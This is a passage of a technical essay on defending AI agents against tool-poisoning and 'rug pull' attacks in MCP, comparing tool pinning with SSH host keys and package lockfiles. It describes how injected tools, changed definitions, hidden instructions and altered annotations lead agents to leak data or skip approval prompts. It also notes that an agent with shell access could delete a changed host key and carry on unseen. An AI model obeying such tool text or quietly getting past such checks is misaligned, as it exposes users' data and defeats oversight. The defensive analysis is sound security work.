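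In the more relevant runs, the script left the genuine tools alone and added a new one during the task, with a description that presented it as a required step. The attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average (78% for GPT-5.4, 62% for Gemini and 38% for Claude), and the agents still completed 81% of the tasks. It succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data, 62% when it appeared afterwards, and 28% when it appeared just before the final action. The agents never called an added tool that had a neutral name and description.

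Two simple defences stopped the data from reaching the attacker in every condition tested. One rejected a second registration of a tool's name from a different source, and the other limited what third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, so the protection came from the software around the model. But Lee and colleagues used a library that imitates WebMCP and simulated the check on a tool's source. In a real browser, scripts included in a page normally run with the page's own identity, so the browser would need to record which script registered each tool. Searchfox, an index of browser source code, lists a test for a related problem, which checks that a call meant for a withdrawn tool does not reach a new one registered in its place.

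### A check made once

All of these attacks exploit people or software treating a one-time check as valid indefinitely. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that a server that passed an audit may later behave entirely differently. In Cursor, users' approval of a command remained in force after the command had changed. At Mastra, a contributor kept their access after the maintainers no longer had good reason to trust them. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) extends the rug pull from tools to agents that behave well until other agents rely on them.

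The mistake persists partly because approvals are tied to names, and a name can stay the same when the thing it refers to changes. A client can avoid part of the problem by tying each approval to the exact content the user approved. For Cursor, that content was a short command, and for `postmark-mcp` it would have had to include the package's code. When a server runs on someone else's computer, as in the wallpaper example, the client cannot see the code and can compare only what the server publishes and returns.

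## Trust on first use in SSH and package managers

Under trust on first use, a client accepts an identity or some content at first contact, records it, and warns or stops if it later differs. SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, has worked this way since the 1990s, and package managers, the programs that download and install code libraries, do something similar. Both have had to handle legitimate changes, stolen credentials and inattentive users, so their history gives some idea of what to expect if a client treats an AI agent's tools the same way.

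### How SSH recognises a server

Suppose a bookkeeper uses SSH to connect to a server called `ledger`, which holds the supplier accounts. The server's host key has a private half, which never leaves the server, and a public half, which the server gives to anyone who connects. At each connection, the server uses the private half to sign data unique to that session, and the client checks the signature with the public half. An impostor who copies the public half still cannot produce the signature.

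The signature proves that the server holds the key it presented. The client also needs to know that this key belongs to `ledger`. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways to establish that. A certification authority can vouch for each server's key, or the client can keep its own list of names and keys. The list requires no central organisation and became the usual method.

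When the bookkeeper first connects, the list has no entry for `ledger`. OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, displays the key's fingerprint, which is a short hash of the public half, and asks "Are you sure you want to continue connecting". A proper answer takes some effort. As Neef and Wisiol (2022) explain in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, the user has to get the correct fingerprint by another route, for instance from the server's administrator, and compare the two. If the bookkeeper types "yes", with or without doing so, the client adds a line to a file called `known_hosts`:

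```
ledger ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3NzaC1lZDI1NTE5AAAAI...
```

At every later connection, the client looks up `ledger` and compares the key it receives with the stored one. If they match, the bookkeeper sees no warning. If they differ, the client prints a warning in capitals and ends the connection. The warning mentions both possible causes, that "someone is doing something nasty" and that "a host key has just been changed", because the client cannot tell them apart. According to Ubuntu's copy of the OpenSSH manual, the client also disables password login after a mismatch so that an impostor cannot collect the password.

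Users can make the client stricter or laxer. The manual page for its settings, NetBSD's *ssh config.5*, lists these values for the option `StrictHostKeyChecking`:

| Setting | Server not seen before | Server whose key has changed |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuse until the user adds the key by hand | Refuse |
| `ask` (default) | Ask the user | Refuse |
| `accept-new` | Accept and record without asking | Refuse |
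| `no` or `off` | Accept and record without asking | Connect, with some restrictions |

By default, a user can accept an unknown server by typing one word, but must edit a file to accept a server whose key has changed. The `accept-new` setting suits programs that run unattended because it accepts new servers without asking but still stops the program if a key changes.

A match guarantees that the server holds the private key for the public key the user first accepted, but not that the first key was the right one. An attacker who intercepts the bookkeeper's first connection can present their own key, and the client will record it and later warn about the real `ledger`. A match also gives no information about how the server behaves. Ylonen and Lonvick state that if an attacker has compromised the server itself, every session on it is compromised too, and nothing in the protocol reduces the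 damage. A rug pull by the server's own operator would also pass the comparison every time, because the operator keeps the same key.

Ylonen and Lonvick knew that the first connection was weak and recommended that programs should not normally accept unchecked keys by default. They allowed the option because people do not adopt security that is hard to use, and they expected to need it only until a public system for certifying keys emerged. Thirteen years later, when this stopgap protected most of the world's servers, Ylonen (2019) noted in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* that such a system really existed only for secure websites.

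### GitHub's new key

A client that refuses changed keys will also refuse a legitimate server that has to replace its key. This happened to the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2023. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company discovered that the private half of its RSA host key had briefly appeared in a public repository, apparently by mistake. It replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Users whose `known_hosts` file contained the old RSA key then got the warning in capitals, while users who had recorded one of GitHub's other types of key saw no warning.

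The affected users' SSH clients now rejected the real GitHub because its key had changed. Until a user deleted the old key, their client would also have accepted an impostor who had copied that key while it was public. GitHub had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the key. But trust on first use gives a client no way to detect that a saved key has been compromised, because the key itself stays the same when someone steals it.

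Some users may also have encountered the new key early. GitHub says it was briefly in place from around 02:30 UTC, during preparations, two and a half hours before the official change. Anyone who connected then would have seen the same warning with no announcement to explain it. Even later in the day, users had to look outside the warning for an explanation. A Perl developer who got the warning asked on a mailing list whether GitHub had changed its key or the connection was being attacked, and Mottram (2023), in *github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's post.

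Automated workflows could not ask a mailing list about the change, and GitHub warned that some would fail. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, a discussion started by Johnson (2023), a user of laboratory control software reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs. The change also affected the copying of Wikimedia's code to GitHub, according to Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key*. One person wrote a one-line edit to a configuration file to fix this, and another merged it.

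GitHub published several ways to repair the record, all of which began by deleting the old key. The user could then paste in the new one from GitHub's website, or run a command that fetched the current keys over a secure web connection. Both methods get the key without using SSH, so someone who had intercepted only the SSH connection could not have supplied a false one. A user who instead deleted the old key, reconnected and typed "yes" would have been trusting an unverified key, as on first use, but with a concrete reason to suspect an attack. An AI agent with command-line access could take the same shortcut and resume the job without anyone learning of the mismatch. A record meant to restrain an agent therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

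The blogger mjg59 (2023) argued in *Making SSH host certificates more usable* that certificates would have spared users the disruption of GitHub's key change. The client would store the key that signs GitHub's host keys, so GitHub could have issued a new host key signed by that same key. Users would face the same problem if the signing key had to be replaced, but an organisation uses that key less often and can guard it more closely. Ylonen had seen little use of OpenSSH's certificates, mostly because there were no good tools to issue and distribute them.

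### Whether people check

Trust on first use relies on the user to check the fingerprint at the start and to investigate when the key changes. There is little evidence that people do either. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) has a one-word abstract, "No". Gutmann had wanted to test whether users would notice a false key with a fingerprint very similar to the real one. To find out how often users checked at all, Gutmann asked the support staff of two large organisations, each with several thousand computer-literate users, how many people had called or written to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall or find any case over several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because the number of known checks was already zero.

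This evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Gutmann relied on the memory and records of support staff, and a user who asked a colleague or consulted a web page would not appear in either. Still, if checking were common, at least a few of the thousands of users would probably have called support over several years. Ylonen reports the same experience in large companies and adds that users do not understand the warning about a changed key.

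They also have good reason to expect a harmless cause. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them a day, usually with new keys. If reinstallation struck at random, an administrator who returned each day to the same ten servers would find at least one changed key on

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of days, or nearly one a week. Almost none of these would be attacks. Documentation encourages the same expectation. Bitnami's *Learn about the SSH warning 'REMOTE HOST IDENTIFICATION HAS CHANGED'* calls the warning "normal" when an address has passed to a different machine, and explains how to delete the old entry. This is correct advice for that situation, but a user who follows it a dozen times will probably follow it the thirteenth time as well. On an OpenSSH mailing list, Kadel-Garcia (2024), in *SSH host key rotation*, blamed recycled addresses for the number of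 people who switch off the list of known hosts entirely.

Attackers can also exploit the client's more lenient treatment of new servers. Gutmann describes a tool called ssharp, which intercepts a connection and reports a different version of the SSH protocol from the real server's. Keys for the two versions have different fingerprints, so the client has nothing to compare and shows the mild question for an unknown key instead of the alarming warning it should have shown. An attacker could do much the same with agent tools. If a server withdrew `send_notice` and offered `send_notice_v2`, the client would see a new tool rather than a change to one the user had approved. A client that treats new tools more leniently would therefore apply the same leniency to the replacement.

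The messaging app Signal accepts a contact's key at first use and shows only a notice if the key later changes. If the two people have compared keys and marked them as verified, a change blocks messages until the user confirms. The stronger warning therefore goes to people who have shown they will act on it, and others get fewer interruptions they might ignore.

### Ways to explain a changed key

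Developers have tried to give the client evidence about why a key has changed, so that users have to judge fewer changes themselves. The simplest method is to announce new keys in advance. In February 2015 Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer who blogs as djm (2015), introduced a feature that lets a server send its full list of keys after each login, which the client then stores. An administrator can add a new key, wait until regular users have connected at least once, and then retire the old key without anyone seeing a warning. Miller also suggested generating spare keys for emergencies and storing their private halves offline, for example in a safe.

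Sixteen days later, djm (2015) changed the design so that the client asks the server to prove that it holds each new key by signing data tied to that connection. This stops a server from registering somebody else's key as its own, but it also rules out spare keys kept offline, because the server cannot sign with them. OpenSSH now turns on host key updates by default for most users, but the mechanism is only now moving towards a formal standard. Miller (2025) submitted *Host key update mechanism for SSH* to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, and a newer draft followed in April 2026.

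The client accepts announced keys only over a connection that a trusted key has already authenticated. That makes sense for planned changes, but it doesn't help after a key is stolen. A thief with GitHub's old key could have impersonated GitHub and announced their own keys, which the client would have recorded. Users who did not connect during the changeover would also miss the announcement.

Another remedy is to publish fingerprints in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The client can then look up the fingerprint for `ledger` and check it automatically, even at first contact. The DNS answers must be signed, using an extension called DNSSEC, or an attacker could forge them too. Neef and Wisiol searched about 515 million domain names and found fingerprint records for roughly one in 10,000. Of 953,147 popular domains that answered, 105 had records,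 and only 28 of those had records that were both correct and signed.

Hennig, Neef and Mayer later found a slightly higher share among German domains in *Fix it*, 0.04% of 26.5 million subdomains. About half of those they could test were set up insecurely. They wrote to 518 owners of faulty domains, and 27% fixed the fault. Even correct records do little for most users, because OpenSSH does not check them unless the user changes a setting. The server's owner and each user must therefore both act before either gains much from the scheme.

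A client can also ask whether other people see the same key, as Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig proposed in *Perspectives* (2008). In their system, a set of servers called notaries, spread around the internet, regularly connect to SSH servers and websites and record which key each one presents. A client that meets an unknown or changed key asks *n* notaries for their records. A key K has quorum at time *t* if at least *q* of them saw it then:

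number of notaries that saw K at *t* ≥ *q*

A key's quorum duration is how long a quorum of notaries has seen it without a break. The client accepts the key if that duration is long enough. An attacker on the bookkeeper's wireless network can deceive the bookkeeper but not notaries in other countries, so the false key doesn't reach quorum. An attacker close to the server can deceive the bookkeeper and all the notaries. The client then rejects the false key only because it is too new, and will accept it once the attack has lasted longer than the required duration.

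One of the paper's sample policies requires three-quarters of the notaries to have seen the key for more than a day. With eight notaries, that means six, so if three are unreachable, no new key can qualify, even a genuine one. Wendlandt and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff between security and availability, and each client can choose its own thresholds.

In the GitHub case, every notary would have seen the new key once it had spread, which would have ruled out an attack on one user's network. For the first day, though, the key would have been too new for the sample policy. During the half hour that GitHub expected the change to take, some notaries would still have seen the old key, and another of the paper's policies displays "LIKELY ATTACK" when notaries disagree in this way. The evidence for the new key would have grown stronger over the following hours, which seems appropriate for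 a key that nobody had yet explained. Wendlandt and colleagues used their modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year and found the delay negligible. But Ylonen, who has worked with dozens of large companies, had never come across the system in use.

### Pins that browsers abandoned

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), a 2015 web standard, was a stricter form of trust on first use. A website sent browsers hashes of at least two keys, one of them a spare, and told them how many seconds to remember them. During that time, the browser refused any connection to the site that did not involve one of those keys, and users could not bypass the error.

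This protected returning visitors against a certification authority that had issued a false certificate, but a mistake could lock those visitors out. If a site set the period to 5,184,000 seconds (60 days) and then lost its keys, its regular visitors could not reach it for up to that long. An attacker who controlled a site for an hour could pin keys that only they held, return the site to its owner, and demand payment for the keys. Few sites took the risk. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would drop the feature, and removed it in 2019. Firefox followed in 2020.

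SSH has remained in use with a similar rule, partly because a user can always delete the line in `known_hosts`. HPKP stored the pin in millions of browsers, where the site's owner couldn't remove it, and let whoever controlled the site at the time set it. A client that pins tools can prevent an attacker who controls the server from setting the pin by creating it only when the user approves the tool. The client still needs a safe way to replace a pin that has become wrong.

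Browsers moved to Certificate Transparency, which exposes false certificates without blocking connections to a site that has lost its keys. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs that nobody can rewrite without being noticed, and a site's owner can check the logs for certificates they never requested. Package managers have adopted this kind of log.

### Packages, lockfiles and a public record

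A package manager has to decide which version of a library to install, and then whether the file it receives is the right one. Imagine that the server behind `send_notice` is a package called `supplier-notices` in npm's registry. A project that uses it may ask for version `^1.4.2`, which means 1.4.2 or any later version below 2.0.0. Left at that, two installations a week apart could produce different code. So npm also writes a lockfile, with an entry like this for every package it installed:

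```json
"node_modules/supplier-notices": {
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "integrity": "sha512-q8Zt1v..."
}
```

The `integrity` value is a hash of the package's contents. The command `npm ci` installs exactly the versions in the lockfile and stops with an error if a downloaded file has a different hash. This is also trust on first use, because npm accepts whatever the registry supplied when npm first wrote the entry. Unlike a changed SSH host key, a new package version has no effect until somebody runs an update, so the project stays on 1.4.2 even if the publisher releases 1.5.0.

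That makes the update deliberate and lets other people review it. Teams keep the lockfile with their source code, so a new version arrives as a proposed edit to a few lines, which a colleague can examine and automated tests can check before anyone depends on it. Wikimedia updated its copy of GitHub's key in the same way. A reviewer can tell from the hash only that something has changed. Somebody still has to compare the code of the two versions, and a project may have hundreds of packages that its developers didn't choose directly, so most teams read little of the code.

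A project's lockfile doesn't apply when a client fetches an MCP server's latest release at every start, as many clients did with `postmark-mcp`. Specifying an exact version of the server still lets its dependencies change, as in Corelight's tests, while a lockfile fixes their versions too.

Hashes recorded by one project protect only that project. If an attacker could supply one developer with altered code at the first download, that developer's lockfile would record the altered hash. The programming language Go addresses this with a checksum database that all users share. Since 2019, when the `go` command meets a public package version that is not yet in `go.sum`, the file where a project keeps its hashes, it looks up the hash in this database. The database records a version's hash the first time anyone requests it and returns that same hash to everyone from then on. This is still trust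 on first use, but the first use is shared by all users instead of happening separately in each project.

The operator of the database might be dishonest, so the design does not rely on its word. The database is a log in the form of a tree. Each entry has a hash, each pair of hashes combines into another, and so on up to a single hash at the top that depends on every entry below. To show that an entry belongs to a log of N entries, the operator has to supply only about

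log₂ N

hashes, or 25 for a log of 33 million. The `go` command remembers the last signed top hash it saw and requires proof that the present log extends that one. An operator who wanted to give one developer a false hash would have to maintain a separate version of the log for that developer indefinitely, and anyone who compared the two top hashes would have signed evidence of the fraud.

The log establishes that everyone gets the same code, but that code can still be malicious. In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a Go package that imitated a popular database library. The attacker had published a version with a backdoor in 2021, waited for Go's public mirror to store it, and then changed the source repository to point the same version number to clean code. People who read the repository saw the clean code, while the mirror kept serving the backdoored copy, which still matched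 its recorded hash.

Newer features try to make the first acceptance safer by delaying it. In September 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own program, introduced a minimum age for new releases, and npm added a similar option in 2026. The delay gives researchers and scanners time to find malicious versions before they spread. How long to wait is a matter of judgement. The harmful version of `postmark-mcp` was on npm for about a week, so a two-week wait would have blocked it but a three-day wait would not. Waiting also delays repairs, such as the December 2025 release of the Git server that closed a security hole. And it works only if somebody examines new releases during the wait.

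In November 2025 pnpm added an option to refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. Some publishers provide this evidence by attaching provenance, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the package. The option would often catch an attacker who uploads a package by hand with a stolen password, but not the publisher of `postmark-mcp`, who controlled the package from the beginning.

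### How far this carries over to tools

A client could apply the same scheme to agent tools by storing each definition when the user approves it and comparing the stored copy with the new one each time the server sends its list of tools. A match would prove something rather different from what it proves in SSH or a package manager.

| | SSH host key | Package in a lockfile | Tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
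| A match proves | The server holds the same private key | The code is the same | The server publishes the same text |
| It leaves open | What the server does | Whether the code was ever safe | What the server does with a call |
| Ordinary reasons for a change | A new machine, a lost key | A new release | Clearer wording, a new feature |
| After a refusal, the user has | No connection | The old version, still working | The old text, but perhaps not the old tool |

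An SSH client can check only whether a new key matches the old one, and nothing in the new key indicates why it changed. The client therefore has little choice but to refuse every mismatch. A tool definition consists of prose and a schema, and its publisher is expected to improve it. A client that refused every new wording would recreate the conditions in which SSH users learned to delete the old entry without thinking. Instead, the client can compare what the old and new definitions allow. The test for widening does this for schemas, and a person can at least read the two descriptions side by side.

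An SSH client can safely display a hostile key, but a hostile tool description can contain instructions that influence a model. If a client uses the agent's own model to judge whether a changed description matters, the model processes the attacker's instructions before anyone has approved them.

The comparison with packages is closer when the server runs on the user's own computer, because the server is then itself a package. A lockfile with hashes covers the code that will handle each call, and it would have kept a `postmark-mcp` user on the last clean version until somebody chose to update. Most of this protection disappears when the server runs elsewhere. The hash of a definition doesn't cover the code behind it, so it would still match after the switch from euros to cents. A remote tool is more like an SSH server, whose key identifies it but doesn't show how it will behave.

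A shared public log would work less well for tools than for packages. Every user of a given package version should receive the same bytes, so any difference is a sign of trouble. But an MCP server's tool list can depend on the user's permissions, so two clients might receive different lists even when nothing is wrong. A log would have to record which kind of user each list was for.

Package managers differ most from remote tools in who decides when a change takes effect. A package's publisher can release version 1.5.0, but the user decides when to install it and can keep using version 1.4.2 until then. The operator of a remote tool replaces it for everybody at once. If `send_notice` changes after the 17th notice and the client rejects the new definition, the client still has the old text, but the server may no longer run the code that the text described. The agent cannot keep using the approved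 version while somebody reviews the new one. It has to either stop with 23 suppliers still waiting or call a tool that nobody has approved in its present form.

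## Recording a tool's definition and checking it later

A client can catch a change that the server doesn't announce by pinning each tool, in six steps:

1. The client sends `tools/list` and takes the tool's definition from the reply.
2. It puts the definition in a standard form, so that two texts with the same content become identical.
3. It computes a hash of the result, usually with a function called SHA-256.
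4. It shows the definition to the user. If the user approves, the client stores the hash and a full copy of the definition under the server's identity and the tool's name.
5. Whenever it fetches the list again, it repeats the first three steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.
6. If the hashes match, the tool stays available. If they differ, the client holds the tool, which means that it hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. When the user approves the new definition, its hash replaces the old one.

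The hash shows only that something has changed, so the client needs the full copy to show the user what changed. It could compare the copies directly without a hash, but a hash is easier to log, sign or send to another program. Each tool needs its own hash, because with a single hash for the whole list, adding one tool would put every approved tool on hold.

The client should take the server's identity in the fourth step from its own configuration. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, the developer jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that claimed the first one's name and offered an identical definition. The second server inherited the first one's approval when the pin was stored under the claimed name, but not when it was stored under the command that starts the server. For a remote server, the client can store the pin under the web address.

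These checks take little time. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that sits between client and server, hides held tools from the model, and refuses calls to them. It added about half a millisecond to each call and one millisecond to each fetch of the tool list.

### The supplier example again

In standard form, the first definition of `send_notice` is a single line of text, broken here to fit the page:

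```
{"description":"Send a written notice to one supplier.",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{
"recipient":{"description":"Email address","type":"string"},
"text":{"type":"string"}},
"required":["recipient","text"],"type":"object"},
"name":"send_notice"}
```

The keys are in alphabetical order at every level, although the server sent `name` first. Key order has no meaning in JSON, so a server might send the same definition in a different order after a restart or a software update. If the client hashed the text as it arrived, the new order would change the hash, and the client would hold the tool and ask the user to approve a definition whose content had not changed. Lists keep their order because it can matter, so a server that swapped the two names in `required` would still cause a needless mismatch.

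The operator's new definition inserts `"copy_to":{"type":"string"}` before `recipient`. The text is different, so the hash is different, and the client holds the tool.

When the client stops depends on when it fetches the list. With the five-minute time-to-live from the earlier example, it stops before the 30th notice, after sending twelve notices to a server already running the new version. Until then, it can check only its unexpired copy of the old definition, which matches the pin.

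The server chooses the time-to-live, so a malicious server can choose how long its change goes unnoticed. A client can limit this by never keeping a list for more than, say, a minute. In the example it would then fetch the list at 9:03:00 and stop before the 18th notice. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed a tool after the first call and set a time-to-live of five minutes:

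| Client's rule | Requests for the list | Calls allowed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the server's five minutes | 2 | 9 |
| Keep a list for at most one minute | 6 | 1 |
| Fetch the list before every call | 12 | 0 |

Fetching a tool's definition before every call is the safest rule, and it is practical for a client with a handful of tools. For a client with hundreds, reusing each fetched definition for up to a minute or so seems a reasonable compromise.

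### What the hash has to cover

Changes to fields outside the hash go unnoticed. A client that shows users only a tool's name and description might hash only those two. jkelly-dev1 tried several choices of fields on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. Before hashing, the client sorted the keys and replaced each internal reference in a schema with the text it pointed to:

| Fields in the hash | Harmful changes caught, of 8 | Harmless changes flagged, of 3 |
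|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| All fields that MCP defines for a tool | 6 | 1 |
| The whole definition as received | 7 | 1 |

These counts show what a narrow hash leaves out, including the notes on each argument, where an attacker can also hide instructions to the model. They don't estimate how many real attacks each hash would catch, because the developer chose the eight changes.

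Other fields affect the client without necessarily reaching the model. A `readOnlyHint` that wrongly marks a tool as read-only can switch off a confirmation prompt. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a schema can also mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the client copy the argument's value into an HTTP header when it calls a remote server. Machines that relay the request can read that header. If the supplier server marked `text` this way, the header would contain the content of every notice, even though the description the user approved had not changed.

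Sorting keys and resolving references removed two of the three false alarms without losing any detections. The third came from a change in spacing. A client can avoid this false alarm by stripping out extra spaces and invisible characters before hashing, but in jkelly-dev1's test the client then missed one of the attacks, which used invisible characters to make the description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model read. Catching this kind of attack seems worth one extra prompt.

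A client should also hash the same object that it uses. MCP's Python library drops fields it doesn't recognise when it reads a reply. This is harmless if the client uses only the remaining fields. But if the client hashes those and another part of it forwards the original reply, the hash will not cover the dropped fields.

### Partial implementations

The scanner mcp-scan offered pinning from its launch in April 2025, when Invariant Labs accurately described the feature as a way to detect changes to tool descriptions. The PyPI page for version 0.4.2 contains the broader claim that mcp-scan "detects changes to MCP tools via hashing". Ameur and colleagues ran that version, read its code and found that it hashed only the description. It would have detected a request for suppliers' bank details added to the description of `send_notice`, but not the new `copy_to` argument.

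The scanner used MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two texts with the same hash. This weakness matters especially in a rug pull, because the attacker writes both the harmless description and the harmful one. The ordinary scan ran only when somebody started it, so it could not interrupt a task, although a separate proxy mode monitored traffic continuously.

Version 0.4.6, which Snyk publishes as Agent Scan, dropped pinning. Its page lists commands for scanning tools and inspecting their descriptions, but no longer the one for approving a tool by its hash. The program still looks for suspicious text, which can expose a tool that is malicious from the start, but it no longer keeps an approved version to compare against.

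In July 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel added two functions, `fingerprintTools` and `detectToolDrift`, to its AI SDK, a library for building AI applications. The first sorts the keys and then hashes each tool's description, input schema and title with SHA-256, according to the source code reproduced by Socket. The second compares two sets of hashes and returns the names of the tools that a server has added, removed or changed. In the supplier example it would list `send_notice` as changed. If the server replaced that tool with `send_notice_v2`, the function would list `send_notice` as removed and `send_notice_v2` as added, so the developer could treat the pair with suspicion.

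The functions don't cover annotations or the output schema, so a newly added `readOnlyHint` would go undetected. They also run only when a developer calls them. According to Vercel's release note, the application is responsible for storing the approved hashes and responding to any change.

*Tool Fingerprinting*, from the MCP server library FastMCP, gives a recipe but no standard hash, on the grounds that different fields matter to different applications. Its basic example covers the tool's identity and input schema, so it would catch `copy_to` but miss the request for bank details, which is almost the reverse of mcp-scan's choice. A hash meant to protect an approval should include everything the user approved and everything the client acts on, even though developers have different needs.

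A common standard might settle this, but a proposal to add pinning by hash to MCP was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026).

### What a signature adds

A mismatch does not show who changed the definition. The ETDI proposal by Bhatt and colleagues addresses this with digital signatures, which work on the same principle as SSH host keys. The publisher signs the whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client might get the publisher's public key from a trusted registry or with the client software.

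If the signature is invalid, the client rejects the tool. If it is valid, the client compares the tool with the version the user approved. If the version number is higher, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. If the number is the same but the hash has changed, the client records possible tampering and also asks the user. If the number is lower, the tool is an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw, and the client follows its own policy on whether to allow it.

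| Event | Hash alone | Hash and signature |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds `copy_to` | Mismatch | Valid signature, new version |
| An intruder on the server adds `copy_to` but lacks the signing key | Mismatch | Invalid signature |
| An impostor offers a copy of the tool to a new user | Nothing to compare | Invalid signature, if the client has the real publisher's key |
| A thief with the signing key adds `copy_to` | Mismatch | Valid signature, new version |
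| The operator changes the code and leaves the definition alone | Match | Match, valid signature |

The signature helps most against the intruder and the impostor. It adds little against a rug pull by the publisher, who can sign the harmful version too, so protection there still depends on comparing definitions and asking the user. Publishers also have to adopt the scheme and guard their keys, whereas a client can start pinning without anyone's cooperation.

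Neither method shows what the code does. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a definition could include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that a change to that description would require a new version. But the publisher supplies this hash, and nothing forces the running code to follow the description. When a server runs on the user's own computer, the publisher can sign the code as well. But *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the signature also covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency in the release.

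A pin can therefore match when the user would want a warning, as with the blind copies in `postmark-mcp`. Ameur and colleagues staged a change of behaviour behind an identical schema, and it got past pinning and every other rule they tried. A schema may also refer to a document on another website that lists the permitted arguments. Whoever controls that document can change what the tool accepts without altering the definition, and this was the only change that none of jkelly-dev1's hashes detected. A client can refuse to pin such a definition, or fetch the document and hash that too.

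Like any form of trust on first use, pinning also doesn't protect against a definition that was already harmful when it was approved. If the approved description contained hidden instructions, the client would keep accepting them and would raise an alarm only when the publisher removed them.

Kraishan recommends that clients also record a remote server's address and the hash of a local server's package. The address would reveal whether the server had moved, and the hash would reveal new code on the user's computer, as the hashes in a lockfile do.

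### Eight products tested on a wider schema

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to find out whether any asked the user to approve a tool again when its input schema widened. They wrote a test server with a tool called `read_file`. Partway through a session, the server lifted a restriction on which files the tool could read, added an argument called `webhookUrl`, kept the tool's name and description, and announced that its tool list had changed. The client under test fetched the new list and sent a call that only the new schema allowed. The researchers ran four of the products, read the source code of VS Code, and had only documentation for the other three.

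| Product and version | Evidence | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript library 1.31.0 | Test, source code | Sent the new kind of call without comparing definitions |
| MCP Python library 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test, source code | Sent the new kind of call |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | Test, source code | Silent by default, reported a change with drift detection on |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Test, source code | No warning |
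| VS Code 1.139.1 | Source code | Keeps the approval, because it identifies a tool by its name |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation | Refreshes the list, and its permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation | Could not be determined |

The researchers could determine the behaviour of six products, and none of them asked for approval again. The documentation for the other two, which are closed software, describes no such check, but it may be incomplete. Cursor requires a new approval when a server command is edited, but this rule doesn't cover tool definitions, which the server sends after it starts.

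The result is more worrying for VS Code and Claude Code, which people use directly, than for the two MCP libraries and the AI SDK, where a developer can add a check. VS Code and Claude Code also both tie permissions to a tool's name, which is the mistake Cursor made with its commands. The entry for mcp-scan describes an older version, and later versions don't pin tools.

There is little sign that clients have closed the gap since then. In November 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* still called on clients to store a hash of each description at first registration and raise an alert if the description changed.

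### Clients with no approval to renew

Asking for approval again makes sense only if the client asked in the first place. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether 41 open-source programs that can call MCP tools require a person to approve an ordinary tool call by default. The programs were 25 applications and 16 libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of a call through each program's source code. A second agent, from another vendor, repeated this for 20 of the programs and reached the same result every time.

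Thirty-two of the 41 programs had no approval step: all 16 libraries and 16 of the applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven applications asked the user before ordinary calls. Of the other two, Codex CLI based the decision on the tool's annotations and Qwen Code left it to a language model. The researchers also ran seven of the programs with a tool that deletes notes. Five, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, deleted the note without asking.

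The picture is better for well-known commercial products. Yao and colleagues took a sample of destructive tools, a category that includes tools that send messages, and paired each one with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person to approve the call. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%. If none of the seven ever let such a call through unapproved, the share would be

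25 × 60.7% / 32 ≈ 47.4%

so these products seem to ask almost every time. The researchers relied on documentation for them, however, and their figures give every program equal weight, however many people use it.

If a client doesn't ask for confirmation before running a destructive tool, the server usually won't either. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

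A client without an approval step could still pin tools by recording whatever the server offered at the first connection and stopping if that later changed, much as SSH does under its `accept-new` setting. Its users chose to install the server, but they may never have seen the definitions it recorded. The client would also need a way to reach someone who can decide what to do about a mismatch. Twelve of the 16 libraries offer a place where a developer could add the check, either an approval option or a hook that runs the developer's own code before each call.

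By default, Codex CLI skips the prompt for a tool marked as read-only and non-destructive, so a server could stop the prompts for `send_notice` by changing two hints in its annotations. A hash that leaves out annotations, as Vercel's does, would not reveal the change.

Re-approval is most useful in a client that prompts the user for approval once and saves the answer, because the user no longer sees the individual calls.

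## Which changes should need a new approval

A client that saves approvals has to decide which changes cancel them. It could ask the user again whenever anything in the tool's definition changes, as a client that pins whole definitions does. It could instead ask only when a change breaks backward compatibility, or only when a change lets the agent do more than the user agreed to. Ameur and colleagues call this power to act "authority", and their SchemaCaps rule, from November 2026, is meant to detect automatically when a change increases it.

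### A compatible change that gave the agent more power

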